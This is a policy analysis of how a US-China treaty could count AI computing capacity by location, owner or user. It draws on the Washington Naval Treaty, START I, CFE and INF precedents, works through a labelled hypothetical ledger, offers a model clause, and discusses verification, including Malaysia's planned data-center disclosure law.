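If Australia or Canada built a 10,000-ton cruiser, Germany could build another 3,500 tons of ships. Only Commonwealth ships affected the limit. Germany promised to keep to the 35% ratio "in all circumstances", so a larger French fleet would not entitle Germany to more ships.

The agreement lasted less than four years. Germany renounced it in April 1939, arguing that its promise had depended on a friendly British policy, according to World War II Database's *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement*. Britain answered that the notes called the agreement "permanent and definite" and contained no such condition. The formula was clear enough, but it couldn't stop a government that had decided to rearm.

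If allied holdings of 1.5 million H100e tripled in a year, chip-for-chip matching would raise China's cap by 3 million, more than China now has altogether. At nine allied chips to one Chinese chip, the cap would rise by about 330,000. Under either formula, a purchase by Samsung would raise China's cap, so Washington would have a reason to discourage its allies from buying. If the goal is to limit the world's total compute, this option works against it, because each chip an ally added would let China add one, or a fraction of one.

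### One quota for an empire

A shared ceiling avoids that problem because allied growth would use up the American side's allowance. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did this for the British Empire. Article IV, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these limits on capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that formed the core of a fleet:

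| Party | Tons |
|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 |
| France | 175,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 |

Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and India each had a named representative among the signatories, but none had a quota. The treaty's list of British Empire ships to scrap (FCDO, 1924) includes HMAS Australia, an eight-year-old battlecruiser and the only capital ship the Australian navy ever had. The navy scuttled the ship off Sydney on 12 April 1924.

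Lawyers, Guns & Money, a blog that covers naval history, explains that the treaty's framers expected the ship to rejoin the Royal Navy in a war. They had good reason, since Britain's declaration of war in 1914 had bound the whole Empire. No modern American alliance binds its members that way. Germany and France refused to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and Washington could not have ordered them to.

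Australia also consented to the loss. The Royal Australian Navy's *A Loss More Symbolic Than Material?* (2004) argues that Britain could not have put the ship in its quota without the Australian government's agreement. Australia paid for the ship and controlled it. Its government could have refused to countersign the treaty, or accepted the Empire's total while insisting that someone else's ship go. But giving up the ship solved a domestic problem, because it took the largest share of the navy's budget at a time when war loans stood at 68% of GDP and voters wanted money for housing and veterans.

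South Korea would have no such reason to scrap Samsung's chips so that Google could keep more of its own. A bloc ceiling for compute would need an internal agreement on who gets what, as the European Union had under the Kyoto Protocol. Its then 15 members took on a joint 8% cut in emissions and divided it so that Luxembourg had to cut its emissions by 28% while Portugal could increase its own by 27%. The EU already had common institutions for bargaining over this, whereas the United States, Japan and Britain share no equivalent.

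A list of American allies would also bring back the problem of how to name Taiwan, since leaving it out would create a gap.

### Giving allies their own caps

The Washington Treaty treated France and Italy differently from Australia. Although both had fought on Britain's side in the First World War, each signed for itself and received its own quota, a third the size of Britain's. Separate compute caps for allies would work the same way. A practical advantage is that an ally that signed could declare its own clusters and admit inspectors, which a treaty between only the United States and China could not require it to do.

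According to Zubenko, Britain and France resisted this for their missiles because they feared that common ceilings with the United States would make them more dependent on American war plans, and because their arsenals were still too small and incomplete to freeze. The argument about size applies even more strongly to AI chips, because a freeze at present levels would lock Britain into a tiny fraction of the American total just as its government is trying to expand its compute.

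Drafters could offer every ally a minimum allowance, but at 500,000 H100e each, ten allies would have 5 million between them, almost three times what China hosted at the end of 2025. China would probably accept separate caps only if the combined allied total was also limited, which would bring back the bargaining that a bloc ceiling requires.

### Banning transfers

The Washington Treaty also tried to stop its parties from evading the limits by transferring warships. Article XVIII barred them from giving, selling or otherwise transferring a warship that could then join a foreign navy. Article III restricted acquisitions too, allowing new capital ships only as replacements. The naval powers repeated the ban on transfers in Article 22 of their 1936 treaty.

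An annex to START I, the American-Soviet treaty of 1991, barred both sides from transferring to third states the strategic weapons that the treaty limited (First Agreed Statement, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements*). The ban did not apply to "patterns of cooperation" that existed when the two sides signed. The text names no country, but the main beneficiary was Britain, which was buying Trident missiles from the United States.

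A complete ban on transfers would make little sense for chips, because Nvidia sells them worldwide. The naval treaty's shipbuilding rules are a more useful model. Under Article XVI, a party whose shipyards built a warship for a country outside the treaty had to tell the other parties when the contract was signed and when the keel was laid. A compute treaty could require similar notice of large chip sales to allies.

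The greater danger is that a capped country uses its allies' compute. A treaty between the United States and China cannot forbid a Japanese company from renting out its chips, but it can limit what American companies rent. Under this user rule, a Japanese cluster would count toward the American cap while an American laboratory used it, and toward no cap while Japanese companies used it. The same rule would apply to Chinese companies.

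An exemption like the one in START I could undo much of this. Egan recommends enlisting Britain and Australia as trusted partners in frontier AI, partly because data centers in the United States struggle to obtain power and permits. If Washington set up such a partnership before signing and then claimed it as an existing pattern of cooperation, American laboratories could use British and Australian chips without limit. The drafters should instead list each exempt contract with its size in H100e and an end date.

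START I also offers a model for handling short loans of compute. It required each side to base its strategic weapons on its own territory but let bombers stay abroad temporarily. Each side had to report any stay of more than 30 days, and had to report within 48 hours if it had more than 30 bombers abroad at once. A compute treaty could likewise require quick notice of large loans from allies, while counting them toward the cap from the first day.

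Article XVII of the naval treaty forbids any party at war to use warships that it is building for another country. Britain had taken over two battleships that its shipyards had built for the Ottoman Empire in August 1914. A similar clause could forbid the United States or China to take over chips that an ally keeps on its soil in a crisis. Either country might break this promise in a real emergency, but the violation would at least be obvious.

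A limit on borrowing looks like the best of the six options for allied compute at its present size. It leaves allies free to buy chips and counts those chips when they add to what a capped power can do. It should probably come with a right to reopen the treaty if allied holdings pass an agreed level. Article XXI of the naval treaty let any party call a conference if changed circumstances affected its naval security, and it provided for a review of technical developments after eight years. A treaty on chips would need a review every year.

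### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The United States could easily borrow French compute in an emergency, which it could not have done with a French missile submarine. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 2 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in under three minutes. An ally with idle chips could run an American model the same day. A large training run would take longer to set up, because the ally would first have to move its own customers off the chips and engineers would have to test the cluster.

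The ally can also take its chips back just as fast, so China would be wrong to treat all allied compute as permanently American. But the borrower would keep any model it trained on them, so a treaty should count borrowed compute at its peak, as it would for Chinese rentals.

Britain and France argued mainly that they commanded their nuclear forces independently. How well that argument applies to compute depends on what the ally does with its chips. Mistral trains its own models and decides what to release, so its cluster resembles the French nuclear force fairly closely. Nscale, the British company that also rents chips to ByteDance's subsidiary, is very different. In October 2025 it announced plans to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, roughly half of them in Texas and the rest in Norway, Portugal and Britain. If Nscale owns them, they count as about 500,000 H100e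 of allied compute. But Microsoft would decide what ran on them, so Beijing could infer very little from British ownership about whose power they added to.

Some cases fall in between. A South Korean laboratory could train a model on its own initiative and at its own expense, then give the weights to the US government. No American would have used the chips, so a limit on borrowing wouldn't apply unless the Americans had ordered or paid for the training. Inspectors might find it hard to tell a commissioned model from a gift.

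A small allied cluster also matters less on its own than a small allied nuclear force did. One British submarine could destroy several Soviet cities, whereas Isambard-AI, with 5,400 H100e, would need more than four years to do the work that the full Aolani cluster could do in 90 days. Such clusters matter mostly if someone can combine them, and slow connections between distant sites make that harder for training than for running finished models. This weakens the case for counting every allied chip.

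American influence over chip supply strengthens the case for counting allied compute. Washington had no control over how many missiles France built, but most allied AI chips are American designs that need an American export license or an exemption from one. China could argue that the United States can limit allied growth and would be choosing not to. Washington could reply that refusing licenses to Japan or Germany would damage the alliances, and that even the AI Diffusion Rule set no quota for America's 18 closest partners. But that political objection is weaker than the argument that it had no control over French missiles.

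### Pax Silica and the case for a bloc count

Pax Silica is a US-led group that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centers. It began in December 2025 with a handful of countries. In June, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed members including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the UAE and Qatar, with France represented only through the EU.

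On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. The signatories call themselves "aligned partners" in a "common cause" and describe protecting sensitive technology as a shared endeavor. They also plan working groups on supply chains, security and AI adoption.

Beijing could cite this language and other statements by American officials. At a Hudson Institute event, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented Pax Silica as part of winning the AI race and making American-led systems the global default. In August the State Department drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed a related statement on AI. *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says the department called signing the Pax Silica Declaration "a commitment" in the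 letter and warned that countries joining China's rival framework would probably be excluded. If the United States tells other countries to choose a side, it can't easily object when China counts their compute by side.

But none of this gives Washington a claim on allies' chips. The founding Pax Silica Declaration encourages partnerships on compute and data centers and cooperation in enforcing each country's own policies. It has no clause on pooling or lending compute and is not legally binding. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes a hub-and-spoke arrangement with few tangible results by the summer of 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* finds that members joined for what they can supply, such as chipmaking in Japan and South Korea or minerals in Australia. The San Francisco signatories did not settle on a term for the technology.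 According to a footnote, "super intelligence" means "artificial intelligence" to some of them.

Members also don't seem to act as a bloc. Days after signing, Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with Beijing, and Singapore's prime minister discussed practical cooperation there, according to The Standard. Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO and is a military ally of Russia. Canada, one of America's closest allies, was not a member of Pax Silica when Bean wrote. Counting the bloc's compute by membership would therefore include Kazakhstan's chips and leave out Canada's.

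Demanding a bloc ceiling would also be awkward for Beijing, because it would mean asking for a treaty that formally recognizes a grouping China publicly opposes. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the signatories "an exclusive small circle". VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry said it opposed closed groupings and dividing countries along ideological lines. The article also reports the State Department's statement that Pax Silica was not meant to isolate anyone.

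Pax Silica therefore strengthens China's case mainly on chip supply. It is good evidence that members will help keep advanced technology away from hostile powers, which could hold down China's compute while their own grows, but it does little to show that they would lend their chips to American laboratories. If the members agreed to share computing capacity, China could reasonably ask to count whatever capacity they had promised to the United States.

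## Writing one rule: a worked ledger

The rules are easiest to compare when applied to the same list of clusters. The ledger below is invented, though cluster F is about the size of China's estimated domestic stock at the end of 2025. All figures are in thousands of H100e, and only the United States and China have caps.

| Cluster | Owner | Place | User | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | American | United States | American | 10,000 |
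| B | American | Abu Dhabi | American | 500 |
| C | Emirati | Abu Dhabi | American | 300 |
| D | American | Johor, Malaysia | Chinese | 400 |
| E | Singaporean | Johor, Malaysia | Chinese | 200 |
| F | Chinese | China | Chinese | 1,800 |
| G | British state | Britain | British | 200 |
| H | Chinese | Malaysia | Malaysian | 100 |

The clusters add up to 13,500. Each rule divides that total differently.

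| Rule | United States | China | Uncounted | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 10,000 (A) | 1,800 (F) | 1,700 | 5.6 to 1 |
| Owner | 10,900 (A, B, D) | 1,900 (F, H) | 700 | 5.7 to 1 |
| User | 10,800 (A, B, C) | 2,400 (D, E, F) | 300 | 4.5 to 1 |

Clusters A and F hold 87% of the compute, and each counts toward the same country under every rule. The dispute is over the other 1,700. The American total varies by 9% between rules, but China's varies by a third, so China has more at stake in the wording.

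### A ratio and a freeze

Suppose the treaty allowed the United States five times as much compute as China. If the American total stayed at its current level, China's limit would be a fifth of that total.

| Rule | China's limit | China's count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 under |
| Owner | 2,180 | 1,900 | 280 under |
| User | 2,160 | 2,400 | 240 over |

China does best when chips count by owner, and the United States does best when they count by user. An ownership rule adds two clusters to the American count: B, in Abu Dhabi, and D, the American-owned cluster in Johor that a Chinese company uses. It also lets China rent chips without adding to its own count.

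The result also depends on whose total stays fixed. If China's total stayed fixed, the United States would be 1,000 over its limit when compute is counted by location and 1,400 over when it is counted by owner, but could add 1,200 when it is counted by user.

A freeze would set each country's limit at its own count on the day the treaty started. No country would be over its limit that day under any counting rule, so the choice of rule would matter only once the counts began to change. Suppose the Chinese company's lease on D ended and an American laboratory took it over. The chips would have the same owner and stay in Johor, so the totals by location and by owner would not change. By user, the American total would rise to 11,200, which is 400 over its limit, and China's would fall to 2,000, which is 400 under.

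Washington would have to offset those 400. Under a pure user rule it could do so easily, by having an American cloud company lease 400 of cluster A to Emirati customers. If the treaty used the 5 to 1 ratio instead of a freeze, the American laboratory's takeover of D would move China from 240 over its limit to 240 under it, although no chip would have moved or changed owner.

### Adding the British cluster

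Cluster G belongs to the British state, so none of the three rules counts it toward a cap. If the treaty put it on the American side, the American total would rise by 200 under every rule. With a 5 to 1 ratio, China's limit would then rise by 40. That would help China only a little, since it would still be 200 over its limit under the rule that counts compute by user.

Counting allies favors China under either the ratio or a fixed American ceiling, but G would matter more under the ceiling. If the two sides had agreed on the ceiling before adding G, the United States would have to give up 200 of its own, five times what China would gain under the ratio. If they had included G from the start, the United States would give up nothing at first, but it would have to make room whenever Britain expanded.

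### A fixed order of tests

Each rule leaves out some chips that another would catch, so drafters could apply the rules in sequence. If the first rule assigned a chip to a country without a cap, they would move on to the next.

This rule applies the user test first, then the owner test to any cluster without a capped user. The user test assigns A, B and C to the United States and D, E and F to China. It finds no capped user for H, the Chinese-owned cluster in Malaysia, so the owner test assigns H to China. Only G remains uncounted. The totals are 10,800 for the United States and 2,500 for China, so China would be 340 over a 5 to 1 limit.

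If the owner test comes first and the user test second, D counts as American. The totals become 11,200 and 2,100, and China is 140 under its limit. Both sequences use the same tests and leave the same cluster uncounted. They differ only on D, but counting D as American lowers China's count by 400 and raises its limit by 80, which shifts its position by 480.

The ledger doesn't include any clusters on American soil with a Chinese tenant, such as the chips ByteDance has reportedly rented from Oracle. Beijing could argue that the rule should put the owner or the location first for these clusters because Washington could take the chips back in a day.

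### Splitting a chip between owner and user

The treaty could instead assign half of each chip to the owner's country and half to the user's. The United States and China would then each have 200 of cluster D. Each country's total would be the average of its owner and user totals, which is 10,850 for the United States and 2,150 for China, with 500 uncounted. China would be 20 under its limit, and a mediator might find the formula attractive because the result is so close to the ratio.

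It has the same weakness as a discount on rented chips. An American laboratory could train on all 300 of the Emirati-owned chips in cluster C, but only 150 would count toward the American cap. The other 150 would be counted for the UAE, which has no cap.

A better version would split a chip only if its owner and user both came from capped countries. D would still be divided equally, while C would count fully as American and E and H fully as Chinese. The United States would have 11,000 and China 2,300, which is 100 over its limit. Only G would be uncounted.

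### Counting some chips twice

Drafters could also count a chip toward a country's cap if that country's companies own or use it. The United States would then have 11,200 and China 2,500, which is 260 over China's limit. D would appear in both totals and G in neither.

US export controls already combine a location test with a headquarters test. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes license requirements for advanced chips going to China and for exports anywhere in the world that involve companies headquartered in China. A sale that meets both tests still needs only a license, whereas compute counted twice under a cap uses up allowance on both sides.

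The two totals add up to 13,700, more than all the compute in the ledger. That is acceptable if each total is meant to measure what one country owns or can use, and if the negotiators know about the overlap when they set the caps.

This rule is hard to evade, because a company has to give up both ownership and use to remove a chip from its country's count. But it would discourage American companies from renting to Chinese ones. The 400 chips in D count against both countries' caps, so they use up 800 chips of allowance in total. If the American owner sold them to a Singapore company and the Chinese tenant stayed, the American count would fall by 400 and China's would not change. Rentals would therefore tend to move to owners from countries outside the treaty, where inspectors would have less access.

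The lease on D also has a different effect here. If an American laboratory took it over, the American total would stay at 11,200 because D already counted through its owner. China's total would fall to 2,100. Under a freeze, the laboratory could use the chips without a new allowance, and China could add 400 elsewhere.

### Two ceilings at once: the treaty on tanks in Europe

Another way to combine rules is to give each one its own limit. At a November 1999 summit of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), thirty countries agreed to do this for tanks and other heavy weapons in the *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999).

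The treaty they were revising dated from 1990 and set a ceiling for each bloc. NATO and the Warsaw Pact could each have 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, and each alliance divided its total among its members, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved before the treaty took effect in 1992, and some of its former members later joined NATO. A compute treaty that set one cap for each of today's alliances could go out of date just as quickly.

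The adapted treaty replaced the bloc limits with two limits for each country. A national ceiling limited a country's own tanks anywhere in the treaty area, and a territorial ceiling limited all tanks on its soil, including foreign ones.

| Country | National ceiling, tanks | Territorial ceiling, tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,444 | 4,704 |
| Poland | 1,730 | 1,730 |
| Russia | 6,350 | 6,350 |
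| United States | 1,812 | None, as it has no territory in the area |

An American tank in Germany would have counted against both the American national ceiling and Germany's territorial ceiling. Germany could have kept as many of its own tanks at home as its national ceiling allowed and still had room for 1,260 foreign tanks. Poland's two ceilings were equal, so it could have hosted foreign tanks permanently only by keeping fewer of its own.

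Under the treaty, a country could generally raise a ceiling only if another lowered its own by the same amount. Foreign forces needed the host's explicit consent in advance. For exercises and temporary deployments, a host could exceed its territorial ceiling by 153 tanks, or, in some countries, by 459 in exceptional circumstances. Exceeding the ceiling by more than 153 would have triggered a conference of all the parties within seven days.

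Combat aircraft had national ceilings but no territorial ones, because NATO rejected Russia's request for them. A territorial count is less useful for aircraft because they can move between countries in hours, and rented compute can move even faster.

### Why the adapted treaty never took effect

All 30 countries had to ratify the agreement before it could enter into force. Only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine did, and Ukraine never deposited its ratification. As Graef explains in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, NATO members refused to ratify until Russia kept promises it had made at the same summit to withdraw its forces from Moldova and Georgia. Russia removed some munitions from Moldova and signed a withdrawal agreement with Georgia in 2006, but the status of the breakaway regions in both countries remained unresolved.

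Russia complained that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined NATO in 2004 but had no limits under the 1990 treaty. That treaty had no procedure for adding new members, and the three countries could not join the adapted treaty until it entered into force. In a statement in the Dutch Treaty Database, Russia's parliament warned of "grey areas" where NATO might station troops and weapons.

Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in December 2007 and left in November 2023. NATO members then suspended it too.

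The counting system doesn't seem to have caused the failure. NATO accepted in 2002 that Russia had met the adapted treaty's weapons limits. The dispute was over Russian forces in countries that wanted them gone. A later attempt at compromise stalled in 2011, partly because Russia would not accept the principle of host consent. But the adapted treaty never took effect, so its two ceilings offer a precedent for drafting but don't show that the system works.

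The uncapped Baltic states are the closest parallel to Malaysia or the UAE under a compute treaty between the United States and China. Bringing host countries into the treaty would close the gap, but requiring all of them to ratify it first would let any one of them block it. The United States and China could start with a treaty between themselves and let host countries join later.

### Which two ceilings would suit compute

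The ledger can also be read as three separate counts, with every cluster appearing once in each.

| Country | Owned | Hosted | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10,900 | 10,000 | 10,800 |
| China | 1,900 | 1,800 | 2,400 |
| UAE | 300 | 800 | 0 |
| Malaysia | 0 | 700 | 100 |
| Singapore | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Britain | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The European treaty would suggest limits on the first two columns. But if only the United States and China signed, a limit on hosted compute would add almost nothing in this ledger, because all the compute in each country belongs to that country's own companies. The 1,500 in the UAE and Malaysia would have no territorial limit unless those countries joined.

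Separate limits on owned and used compute would work better between two parties. D would count for 400 against the American ownership limit and 400 against China's user limit, so nobody would have to decide which country to assign it to. With a 5 to 1 ratio in both columns, China would be 280 under its ownership limit and 240 over its user limit. It could meet both by ending 520 of the 600 it rents and buying 280.

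That would be a hard bargain for Beijing, which would have to give up the rentals first and then find the chips, partly from suppliers that Washington controls. The two governments would also have to negotiate two ceilings and check two sets of records. In return, neither could escape its limits by selling chips and leasing them back, or by leasing out chips it owns.

### A model clause

The clause below applies its tests in a fixed order, because this approach needs only one number for each country and can work with two signatories. It first tests who uses the chips, so that rented chips count toward the country that can train on them. The time limits are illustrative. "Party" means the United States or China, and "entity" means a government body or a company.

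1. Each chip counts toward at most one cap. It counts toward the Party whose entity uses it. If neither Party's entity uses it, it counts toward the Party whose entity owns it. If neither Party's entity owns it, it counts toward the Party on whose territory it stands.
2. A company belongs to the state where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, unless entities of another state control it. In that case it belongs to the state of those entities.
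3. The user is the entity that decides which programs run on the chip. Reserved capacity counts in full until the reservation ends. If a company and its affiliates rent less than 12 million TPP in total from all suppliers, the owner counts as the user.
4. A Party gives 14 days' notice before its entity sells chips. The count changes when the buyer confirms receipt in the register. A seller that keeps a right to use the chips or buy them back still counts as their owner.
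5. When a lease ends, paragraph 1 applies again from the next day. If this puts a Party over its cap, it has 90 days to remove the excess, and an equal amount of its compute stays switched off until then.
6. If an ultimate parent moves its headquarters to a state outside the treaty, its chips and rentals count as before for two years.
7. If a state outside the treaty seizes a site, the chips count as before for 90 days. After that, the host counts as their owner, and as their user unless a Party's entity uses them. If a Party seizes a site, the chips count toward that Party at once.
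8. If one Party's order ends the other's access to chips, the other may replace a quarter of the lost compute each year.

Part of paragraph 4 comes from Scher and colleagues, whose draft requires 14 days' notice of chip transfers and approval from the treaty's technical body. Under their draft, the body would approve most sales between members and refuse most sales to outsiders. A treaty between only the United States and China couldn't refuse sales to outsiders without ending most of Nvidia's export business, so the clause requires only notice. The register resembles one in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), where each sale requires an update with the chips' new owner and location.

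### Running the clause on the ledger

Under this clause, the United States starts with 10,800, China starts with 2,500, and only G is uncounted. If the American owner of B sold it to an Emirati fund and leased it back, the counts would not change, because the user would still be American. If Emirati companies took over B completely, the American count would fall by 500. That seems right, provided the sale is real and no American laboratory returns as a tenant.

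If the Chinese company's lease on D ended, the chips would count toward the American cap even if they sat idle. Cutting off that tenant would therefore use up 400 of Washington's allowance. Cutting off the Chinese tenant of E would use none of it, because that cluster has a Singaporean owner and would no longer be counted. A government close to its cap might therefore try to end rentals from foreign companies before rentals from its own.

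Without paragraph 6, a parent company's move could change the counts in odd ways. If one Chinese company rented both D and E and moved its headquarters to Singapore, China's count would fall by 600, and the American count would rise by 400 because D would pass to its owner's country. Paragraph 6's two-year delay gives inspectors time to check whether anyone in China still controls the company. If someone does, paragraph 2 would keep its rentals on China's count after the delay ends.

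Seizure is harder to handle fairly. If Malaysia seized D, the American owner would lose its property and the Chinese tenant would lose its access. Under the European treaty, a state that lost control of its weapons was not automatically free of its obligations. That makes sense where separatists or a neighbor's troops might hold the tanks, but if the same rule applied permanently to chips, 400 chips that China could no longer use would keep counting toward its cap. The clause counts them for only 90 days. If Malaysia then rented the chips back to a Chinese company, they would count toward China's cap again.

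### Whom the clause favors

Most of these choices favor the United States, at least with the clusters in this ledger.

| Choice | Favors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| User before owner | United States | D counts as Chinese |
| Owner as the second test | United States now, perhaps China later | It adds H to China's count, but also stops American companies from leasing their way under the cap |
| Control can override headquarters | Probably the United States | Chinese companies have more reason to work through Singapore |
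| Reserved capacity in full | United States | Chinese companies rent 600 from foreign owners, American ones 300 |
| 90 days after a lease ends | United States | D would fall back on the American count |
| Two-year delay after a move | Probably the United States | Chinese companies gain more by moving |
| 90 days after a seizure | Neither, by much | 800 of the American count is in the UAE and 700 of China's is in Malaysia |
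| Gradual replacement after a cutoff | China, compared with none | Washington can cut off more of China's compute than Beijing can of America's |
| Leaving out G | United States | Britain can expand without using American allowance |

Beijing could ask for a better ratio in return. The United States has 4.3 times as much compute as China under this clause, and 5.6 times as much when compute is counted by location. A treaty could fix the ratio at 4.3 to 1 with this clause or at 5.6 to 1 with a location rule, and neither country would have to change how much compute it has on the first day.

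The two treaties would diverge after that. If American companies added 1,000 in Abu Dhabi for their own use, the clause would put the United States over its limit. If Chinese companies rented another 500 in Johor, the clause would put China over. The location rule would count neither addition. A better ratio can compensate a country for the chips it has when it signs, but not for where its companies expect to expand.

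## Checking the declarations

Under the model clause, inspectors would first establish who uses a chip, then who owns it, and finally where it is. The location would be the easiest to check and the user the hardest, because a large data center is hard to hide, while the contract that names its tenant may exist only in two companies' files.

### The evidence for each rule

To check a location count, inspectors need a list of sites and the number and model of the chips at each. A rival could look for sites missing from the list on its own, because satellite images show new halls, cooling equipment and power lines. But images can't show whether a hall holds AI chips or ordinary servers, so someone has to go in and count the chips.

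Inspectors wouldn't have to open every rack. Suppose the operator of a 500-rack site had declared 25 racks as ordinary servers when each held 72 B200s, about 4,500 H100e in all. If inspectors opened 60 of the 500 racks at random, they would have a better than 95% chance of finding at least one of the 25.

An ownership count also needs purchase records, share registers and proof of who is behind each company. A rival could gather some of these records on its own, since a handful of companies make nearly all AI chips and listed companies publish accounts. Singapore and Malaysia sell company records to the public, but the Cayman Islands keeps shareholder lists private. Reporters could trace Megaspeed to its Singapore parent from public company records, but they couldn't establish who was behind the parent. Inspectors would also have to check serial numbers on site against invoices, because a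 share register doesn't show which machines a company owns.

To check how the chips are used, inspectors need rental contracts, proof of each customer's identity, and records of who ran jobs on them. Without help, a rival could learn almost none of this except from press leaks and occasional stock market filings.

| Rule | What a rival could gather alone | What depends on the owner, operator or host |
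|---|---|---|
| Location | Site images, rough size, some power data | Entry to the site and the chip count |
| Owner | Accounts of listed companies, public registers | Invoices, private shareholder lists, side agreements |
| User | Press reports, a few filings | Contracts, identity checks, usage records |

A rule based on location is therefore the easiest to check, followed by one based on ownership, and a rule based on use is much harder. Checking ownership or use also depends on the chip count, because knowing who owns or rents a cluster is of little help without knowing its size.

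The United States could check a user rule more easily than China could. American export rules already push chip suppliers to collect customer records from foreign data centers, and Katten advises operators to track the compute they allocate to each group of related customers. China has no similar leverage over American companies in Abu Dhabi. A treaty would have to give both governments the same records so that China would not have to rely on the United States for evidence about American companies.

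### Why power use does not give a chip count

A utility can meter a site's electricity use without entering it, but Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* calls it virtually impossible to work out the number of AI chips from power use alone. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000, but either may draw less in practice. Processors, storage, networking and cooling also use power, and their share varies from site to site.

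The table shows what a steady 100 megawatts could mean if a whole site draws twice as much power as its AI chips, the same ratio as in the Gulf estimates.

| What the site runs | AI chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H100s at full rating | 71,000 | 71,000 |
| B200s at full rating | 50,000 | 125,000 |
| B200s at 80% of rating | 62,500 | 156,000 |
| Ordinary servers only | 0 | 0 |

Chips in storage draw no power, so a cap that counts them from the day they clear customs can't rely on power meters. Power data can still reveal large discrepancies. If an operator declared 10,000 H100e at a site that drew 100 megawatts, inspectors would have a strong reason to visit.

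### What Malaysia knows about its own data centers

Malaysia had approved 117 data center projects by November 2026, of which 55 were operating. On 12 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government would require operators by law to disclose their electricity use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the main type of AI chip) they import. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the government also wants to know where each data center is, who operates it and which large cloud companies are behind it. The Digital Ministry expects to bring a bill to parliament in 2027.

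The planned duty would leave large gaps in a treaty count. It applies only to GPUs under US export controls (The Straits Times, *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, 2026), so an operator could install Huawei processors without declaring them. Johari also hasn't specified whether operators must report chip models and serial numbers. If declarations omit the models, 10,000 declared chips could amount to about 3,000 H100e if they were A100s or 25,000 if they were B200s.

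An import figure also doesn't show what is still in the country. Johari said on 12 November that some tenants had rented space, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. Six days later he said he had not yet seen documents proving this, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Malaysia has regulated the export and transit of powerful American AI chips since July 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Johari's ministry planned to check shipping manifests with the customs department, but a smuggler is unlikely to file an accurate manifest.

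The government knows even less about users. In late November the trade ministry said it did not yet have details from operators about their customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that this was understandable, because Malaysia had never required operators to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements. He added that colocation operators, which rent space and power to tenants with their own servers, may have little idea who ends up using the computing power. Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was such a tenant, according to *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*.

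Johari acknowledged this gap in a written reply, where he also said the ministry would collect customer information under the new requirements. For that to work with colocation, the law would have to apply to tenants that run servers as well as to their landlords, because a landlord can identify its tenants but not the customers who rent the tenants' chips.

Johari also wants Washington to name the companies that intend to bring GPUs into Malaysia, and Nvidia to be open about its buyers. In return, he has offered to confirm details to US authorities on request. A treaty register could combine the exporter's sales records with the host's site records, but Malaysia would have to agree to take part.

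### Inspections in a country that has not signed

A treaty between the United States and China can't oblige Malaysia to admit inspectors. American and Soviet negotiators faced this problem in 1987, because many of the missiles covered by the INF Treaty were based in other countries. Three days after signing the treaty, the United States signed a separate agreement in which Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain consented to inspections (US Department of Defense, *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium*). The Soviet Union needed similar consent from East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

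The agreement let Soviet inspectors visit American missile sites in the five countries. Los Angeles Times' *For NATO Allies, Political Relief but Military Concerns* reported that they would begin by counting the 429 American missiles sent to Europe since 1983. For later visits, the main steps were:

- The Soviet Union notified the United States, which immediately told the host country.
- The host approved the inspectors' flight plan within 90 minutes.
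- The inspectors landed at an agreed airport, where American and host officials could examine their equipment.
- Once the Soviet side named the site, the host had to help the team reach it within nine hours.
- The inspection could last 24 hours, or up to 32 with an extension.

The hosts could object to inspectors with criminal records, choose the route to the site, nominate officials for the escort and call a meeting within five days. The United States also promised to get their consent before accepting any changes to the inspection rules that directly affected them. But the hosts took on no duties under the INF Treaty itself, and the United States remained fully responsible to the Soviet Union for its own sites.

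A compute treaty could use most of this. But private companies run the data centers in Johor, whereas American forces controlled the missile bases, so Malaysia would also need a law requiring those companies to admit inspectors.

It is also less clear which government should arrange access. Under the model clause, an American-owned cluster in Johor with a Chinese tenant counts toward China's cap, so Beijing would have to negotiate access to American property. It would be simpler for both governments to sign one agreement with each host country, covering every large cluster there. The UAE might find this awkward, because it would have to admit Chinese inspectors after promising Washington that it would cut its AI ties with China.

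If a host refused to sign, the two governments could, without its help, bar their own companies from owning or renting large clusters there. The prospect of losing American and Chinese customers would give the host a strong reason to sign.

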